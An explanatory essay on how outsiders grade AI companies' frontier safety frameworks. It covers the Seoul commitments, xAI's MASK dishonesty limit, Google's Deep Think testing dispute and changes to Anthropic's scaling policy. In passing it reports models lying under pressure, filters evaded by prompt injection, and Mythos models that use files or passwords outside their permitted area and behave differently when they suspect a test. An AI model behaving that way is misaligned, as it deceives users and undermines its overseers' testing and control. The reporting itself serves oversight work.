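Under SA8000, factories normally hire and pay their own certifiers, as plants in Gujarat hired their auditors. One disaster can't show that this arrangement caused the failure. The inspectors may have been careless or poorly trained, or the factory may have deceived them. A manager who expects an auditor can unlock the doors for the day, so even an honest auditor would report that they were open.

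Unannounced backchecks by a different firm would have been more likely to find locked doors. Finding them would also have had to lead to consequences. The regulator in Gujarat could shut a plant down, while a private certifier can do little more than refuse or withdraw its certificate.

### When a second measurement can settle the matter

The Gujarat reform depended on conditions that many other fields lack. Each pollutant had a numerical limit, and auditors and backcheckers used the same equipment and procedures. The plants were still operating ten days after an audit, so backcheckers could measure almost the same thing. A nuclear explosion happens only once. In other fields, a second team can repeat the test without settling the dispute, because evaluators may disagree about, for example, whether an AI model gives a novice "significant" help. Paying auditors for accuracy is difficult in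 such cases, because the payer first has to decide which answer is accurate.

The reform left some opportunities to mislead. Under both systems, plants knew in advance when auditors would come and could run their pollution controls properly for those visits. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check.

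## The Seoul AI safety commitments and the attempts to grade them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own limits, unlike the Gujarat plants, which had to meet pollution limits set by the authorities. The companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks stating the level at which a model's risk would be intolerable and how they would test for it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below that level. The promises are voluntary and the agreement created no inspectorate, so outsiders have tried to judge from public documents whether the companies are keeping them.

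### What the companies promised

The original signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025.

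Some companies had already made similar promises. According to Fortune (2025), several leading developers agreed at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public models more powerful than the current state of the art. xAI did not publicly join that pledge, but it signed the Seoul commitments.

The Seoul text asks each company to take four steps:

- Assess a model's risks before deploying it.
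- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated", and check whether a model has reached them or is getting close.
- Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- Continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, and otherwise not develop or deploy the model at all.

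Each company was to show how it did this in a framework published by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to assess this.

### Words that each company could define

The commitments don't define "severe", "intolerable" or "adequately". The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying the commitments to assess risks during training, consider test results from outsiders, consult the company's government about the thresholds and share information with that government in private. A company may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company makes that judgement itself.

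In the last paragraph of the commitments, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models. A company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsiders are involved. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a blog post that compared the text with what companies were already doing, noted that the promise is to explain outsiders' involvement rather than to involve them.

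The companies defined these words differently. The table shows four companies' thresholds for help with biological weapons, based on passages quoted by METR.

| Company | Who receives the help | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
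| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft ("High") | People with medium skills, such as a scientific education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | Enough to enable that person to develop a biological weapon |

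A model that helps science graduates but not beginners might cross Microsoft's threshold and stay below G42's. Both companies would be keeping their Seoul commitments, because each was free to set its own threshold.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. The other eight signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The number depends on what qualifies as a framework. An earlier edition of METR's report links to safety documents from IBM and Samsung, and including those two companies would bring the count to fourteen.

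Publishing a framework also fulfils only part of the promise. By METR's count, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain both, along with capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Two months after that count, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development.

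### How outsiders grade a framework

Outsiders grade a framework by listing criteria, searching the document for passages that meet each one, scoring what they find and combining the scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, did this for METR's twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted some more heavily than others. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score with the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with its grade can identify the specific scores and reasoning it disputes.

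Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on testing and 20% on management, and another scores the reverse. If these two criteria count equally, each company averages 50%, but the peer ceiling is 80%.

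| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling of 54% suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But that figure may be somewhat too high, because scoring involves judgment, and picking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick overly generous ones.

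The ceiling is lowest for analyzing risks and setting thresholds, the part the Seoul promise depends on most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks also say the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company broke its word. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking its own rules.

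The criteria include a senior executive responsible for risk and an internal audit, neither of which the Seoul text specifically requires, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The standard comes from earlier work led by one of the researchers, and another group might have chosen different criteria or weights.

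### Where the graders disagree

METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave every company a poor score for defining acceptable risk. These findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework describes a dangerous level of capability, while the SaferAI researchers also looked for a stated amount of risk and a way to measure it.

The graders also disagreed about whether OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds, as companies were asked to do in the Seoul text. *New voluntary commitments* credited OpenAI with a brief explanation, although it found none of the companies' explanations very helpful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, stated in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds. The graders probably read different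 versions of OpenAI's framework, since OpenAI had replaced the first one by then. The institute also noted that Google's framework attributes its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details.

None of these judgments shows what a company does, because a company could act carefully under a vague framework or ignore a detailed one. Some outsiders therefore look for public evidence of what companies do. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments and found a mean score of about 53%. That figure isn't comparable with SaferAI's median of 18%, because the two studies graded different promises by different criteria.

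Even a score for conduct depends on what companies disclose. A missing report is easy to confirm. In July 2025, for example, Fortune pointed out that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. It is much harder to confirm that a company tested a model properly. If the company publishes nothing about a test, a grader can't tell whether it skipped the test or kept the result private. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* avoids this problem by grading only disclosure. For example, it denied xAI a point because the company had not named its largest public sources of training data.

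The Midas Project, a watchdog group, examines individual releases instead of calculating an overall score. Its Watchtower dashboard lists changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of these cases from 2025 and 2026, including disputes involving Anthropic and OpenAI. Two other cases, at xAI and Google, show how a dispute develops when the company supplies nearly all the evidence.

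### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and a fuller version that August. The August version contained something rare in these documents, a numerical limit on a public test. xAI (2025) wrote that its criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A model that scored exactly 50% would therefore fail.

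MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, rather than whether its answers are true. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions and three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, the model might have to speak for a company with a faulty product.
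2. The tester asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two answers.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Questions on which the model has no consistent belief can't count as lies, so a model can score better just by having fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and lie on 60% of those where they have a consistent belief. If the first has consistent beliefs on 800 questions, it tells 480 lies, scores 48% and passes. If the second has consistent beliefs on 900, it tells 540 lies, scores 54% and fails.

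Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. Random error can't explain a rate that far above the 50% limit. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of all such questions, the standard error of a rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the reported rate is about 14 standard errors above the limit.

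According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The model card makes a slightly different argument and never mentions the threshold. In it, xAI says the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. The card also says that xAI ran the usual tests on the model because people can use it for general chat.

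The rule as written has no exception for coding models, so xAI broke it. The company could have appealed to another part of its framework, which says the benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But if xAI can invoke this clause whenever it likes, the rule does little to limit what it releases.

The breach may matter less in a model that mostly writes code, because the limit concerns lying in conversation. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they carry out tasks on their own. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. If so, it made little difference whether xAI kept to the limit.

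### Results close to the limit

In November 2025, xAI reported dishonesty rates of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering, and 46% for the version that answers directly. Gallagher mislabels the 49% as an "honesty rate". Both versions passed, but they were less honest on this test than Grok 4, which had scored 43%.

A result of 49% is weak evidence that a model is below the limit. With the standard error above, a model that would lie on exactly half of all such questions would score 49% or less about a quarter of the time. xAI could have allowed for this with a guard band, for instance by requiring a score below 47%, but its rule has none.

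The result also depends on the instructions the model receives before the test. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a post presenting the test, telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%. An effect of that size could move a model from just above xAI's limit to just below it. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the instructions it gives the model in normal use. This makes the test more realistic, but customers who write their own instructions may get a less honest model.

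The rule also doesn't specify which version of a model has to pass. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalog of AI models, lists another xAI model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. If each mode counts as a deployed system, the model exceeded the limit without reasoning.

xAI's other numerical limit is similarly unclear. The company accepts a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the research group SecureBio. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, and 20% when the questioner used a trick called prompt injection to get past it. For chemistry the figures were 0% and 12%. If the limit applies only to plain questions, these results suggest that the system met it. If it also covers attempts to get around the filter, the system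 may have failed, although the model itself might have refused some of the questions that the filter missed.

The same model card corrected an earlier mistake. In a different, multilingual test of whether models refuse harmful requests, xAI had accidentally used only the English questions for previous models. An outsider could not have noticed this from the earlier model cards.

### A new version of the test

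In December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced its framework with one written to comply with a new California law. The rule on MASK and the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark's risks stayed the same, word for word, but the MASK test then changed.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. It compared this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure that xAI had reported for the original test. Unless the modification made no difference to Grok 4, the comparison mixes two tests. People could also use Grok 4.20 in a mode where several copies of the model work together. xAI gave no MASK result for that mode because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual copies.

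In July, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, reported 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a version of the test that does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The card calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". That description is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 framework, which allows deployment only if the dishonesty rate is below 50%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* used the rectified test again.

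| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Rectified |

The fall from 49% to 0.67% may reflect more honest models, more lenient grading or both. There is a good argument for not counting obvious role-play as lying. A model told to play a dishonest salesman may not be trying to deceive anyone, so counting its answers as lies would produce false alarms. But deciding which answers are obvious role-play takes judgment, and the company bound by the limit also did the grading. To separate the two explanations, xAI could publish the same model's results under the old and new grading, along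 with the answers it reclassified.

### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute about Google was over when new tests were due. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

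The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

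The timing suggests that Deep Think was using Gemini 3.1 Pro but doesn't prove it. Google could have had that model almost ready while still running Deep Think on the older one. The scores are also an imperfect comparison because they compare the updated Deep Think with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the difference may come from Deep Think's extra reasoning, so its previous version would be a fairer baseline.

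Even if Google's first answer was accurate, new tests could still be required. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much an update improves performance, and an old model may perform much better in a new mode. The promise was to check after a large improvement, even though a high score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous.

The second answer is a better defense, because Google may have kept its promise to test if it did run additional evaluations before the launch. The Midas Project had asked about published evaluations, but the passage Gallagher quotes requires Google only to carry them out. The Seoul commitments do call for public transparency about how companies carry out their promises, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. Google could have let outsiders check its claim by publishing the additional results and their dates,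 whether or not the update counted as a new model.

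## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy originally set out which safeguards a model would need at each dangerous level of ability, and said the company would pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to tell whether its models had reached a given level, and it has rewritten both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. In November it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models.

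### The original safety levels

The first policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The pause would have covered both developing and deploying a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

The policy also had an escape clause about competitors. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*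 that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

The first policy set a safety margin, like a guard band, by requiring tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its own rules. It acknowledged that its latest tests were three days late, that some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). The missing margin matters much more than the short delay, because an inspector setting a guard band has to know how far a reading can be from the truth. Anthropic had concluded that nobody could yet predict this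 with confidence for AI models.

Version 2.0 therefore dropped the fixed margin and the tests specified in advance, and instead required Anthropic to make a convincing case that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. It also downgraded an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own, to a prompt for further testing. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer believed that this ability, at the level first considered, called for stronger safeguards.

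### The decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, against biological and chemical weapons. The relevant threshold was whether a model could give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, explained that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high.

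Anthropic's policy required safeguards unless the company could show that a model didn't need them, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them, even if no one had shown that the model was dangerous. Airport staff follow a similar rule if they must open every suitcase that they can't clear, including one that only looks blurred on the scanner. Under a rule that let them open a suitcase only when they saw a weapon, a blurred image would not be enough.

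In 1988, the US government mistook its inability to verify Soviet compliance for evidence of violations, which it called "likely". Anthropic, by contrast, took a precaution without claiming that its model had crossed the threshold.

The precautionary safeguards were manageable. They included filters that screen conversations for help with these weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and better protection of the model's weights against theft. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to get around without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

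Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the company was relaxing the definition of the safeguards at about the time it had to put them in place.

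### A laboratory trial that left the question open

Better evidence did not settle whether the risk was high. In February 2026 Hong and co-authors published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology lab work. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped. If the two groups were of nearly equal size, the percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. The 95% range for the ratio is therefore about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut a novice's chance of success to a fifth or nearly tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have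 needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

The results for individual tasks are somewhat clearer, because more people completed them. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one. The trial makes an enormous effect on novices unlikely, but its results aren't enough to establish that the risk is low or that it is high.

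The participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones had replaced by the time the results came out. Laboratory trials with people take months, so this is likely to happen again. A delay in analysis doesn't change the yield of a 1976 nuclear explosion, but by the time the results of an AI trial are ready, few people may still use the model tested.

Karnofsky wrote on 24 February 2026 that a well-resourced randomized trial had not given Anthropic compelling evidence of high risk. He may have meant this trial, since the date and subject fit, but he did not name it and said its results were still to come.

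### The "grey zone" and the pressure to say no

Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of proof the "grey zone". When he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, he imagined a single line that a model would cross. He thought developers would see the danger early enough to prevent it, with evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. He now considers that a mistake. A company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous, and he expects AI developers to spend a long time in the grey zone.

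A better instrument can narrow such a zone when the measurement's error is known, but nobody has an agreed figure for the error in measuring dangerous AI abilities.

The grey zone mattered more at the higher thresholds because they required far more demanding safeguards. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from hackers working for powerful states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years.

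As a result, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He says he wished the pressure weren't there, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His admission is credible because it casts doubt on his own employer's past judgments, although it also supports the policy change he wanted. His reassurance is harder to assess, because nobody has independently repeated Anthropic's judgments. In Gujarat, the auditors' false reports came to light only when a second team took its own measurements. Someone who helps make a judgment may also fail to notice that pressure has biased it.

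Even before the policy changed, Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which did much of what the threshold would have required, and abolished the threshold two weeks later.

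### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It justifies its changes by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry.

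| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | Commitment for future models | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, at the higher level |
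| Account of the risks | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Plans for safety work | Requirements for future levels, mostly undefined | A Roadmap with public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. In the second, all its competitors can make strong arguments that their own highly capable models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Identifying either situation requires knowing what rival companies are building and how they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. These conditions may be harder to verify than the old thresholds, which concerned the company's own models. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, as it always could.

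The policy also introduced external review. Reviewers receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion of its reasoning and of what the public version leaves out. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. But a review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic's leaders decide that the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

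Anthropic also chooses the reviewers. Since version 3.2, its choice has needed the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, and the trust can demand a review at any time. Karnofsky defended the narrow requirement by saying the practice was new and few suitable reviewers existed. He said Anthropic would seek reviews before it had to.

### The charge of a broken promise

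Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research institute GovAI but speak only for themselves, disliked version 3.0 at first. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger. A report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended the release would attract much less attention.

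Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its own models added. They preferred an open admission, and thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly made up for the loss. Their main remaining objection was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

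Other critics accused Anthropic of making the old commitment look more binding than it was. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the loss of the promise to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as strict filters on biology and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

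Karnofsky replies more directly that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal, and that a pause today would only make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The old text supports the critics, since few readers would take "a public commitment not to train or deploy" as a statement of intent, but it also supports Karnofsky, because it included the escape clause. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would be a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment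 was getting closer.

### A separate document for California

Anthropic wrote another safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal duties such as those under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every obligation.

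Calvin called the compliance document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, the gap matters because the danger that the AI research threshold describes can begin inside the company, when a model helps to build its successors. The public may not see that model until months later. The voluntary policy covers some internal models, because Risk Reports must include those that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. But Anthropic can change that policy whenever its board approves, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

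### The first Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument rather than a list of test results. It makes eight claims about the danger that a model might secretly work against its users or developers, and gives evidence for each. These include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage from unknown ones. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the claim that fails. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

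In one section of the report, Claude reviews the assessment. This may catch mistakes, but a Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of a report about Claude models. METR provided an outside check. According to thezvi, it questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

In September 2026 Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can be more candid when a bad rating does not force it to stop.

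Fewer Anthropic employees are now guaranteed access to the full reports. Version 3.0 promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, Anthropic has had to show it to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says some information has become too sensitive to share widely as the company grows.

Anthropic also judges its own progress on the Roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with the results of its reward programs from April to September. The test was concrete, but Anthropic designed it, ran it and decided that it had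 passed.

### Known and novel weapons in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model in two versions: Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions, for approved users. It states that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

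That is a firmer statement than in May 2025, when the company said only that it couldn't show the risk was low. It is also easier to make, since the required safeguards are already in place. The safeguards' main drawback is that the filters block some harmless questions about biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing. Anthropic says the filters are as hard to defeat as before.

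The CB-2 threshold is more contentious because its definition changed in May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with expert support to make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition requires more ability, because significant help is no longer enough, but less damage, because a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 now counts. A model could therefore cross one version of the threshold and not the other. Anthropic said that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

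In September Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes system card passages that describe the basis for Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
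- The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was, or cited research that was only superficially relevant.

The low feasibility scores and the poor judgment support Anthropic's conclusion, since a leading specialist would presumably do better. The evidence for how much the model helped is weaker than in the Hong trial because it consists of estimates by graders and participants rather than a comparison with teams that worked without AI. The feasibility score is also a proxy, and Anthropic did not set a limit for it in advance, so outsiders can only judge whether its decision seems reasonable. thezvi agrees that the model has not reached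 CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to say that it had.

The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. But Anthropic alone decided whether the model had crossed a threshold.

Behavioral tests can also mislead if the subject acts differently when tested, as Volkswagen designed its cars to do. The new models expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behavior in normal use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, but if the model is more careful when it suspects a test, the figure for normal use could be higher.

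### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's other main threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that models will help build better models, which then help even more, until progress is too fast for people to control. The company has repeatedly redefined this threshold.

| Version | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
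| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, but clearly about progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation |

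In the July version's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled pace would require two normal years' growth (9 × 9, or 81-fold) in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. The doubling must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

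Part of this comparison depends on how fast the company would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to normal. They would have doubled the pace relative to the no-AI case, yet an outsider would see no change. Anthropic decided in July that such a case does not cross the threshold, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

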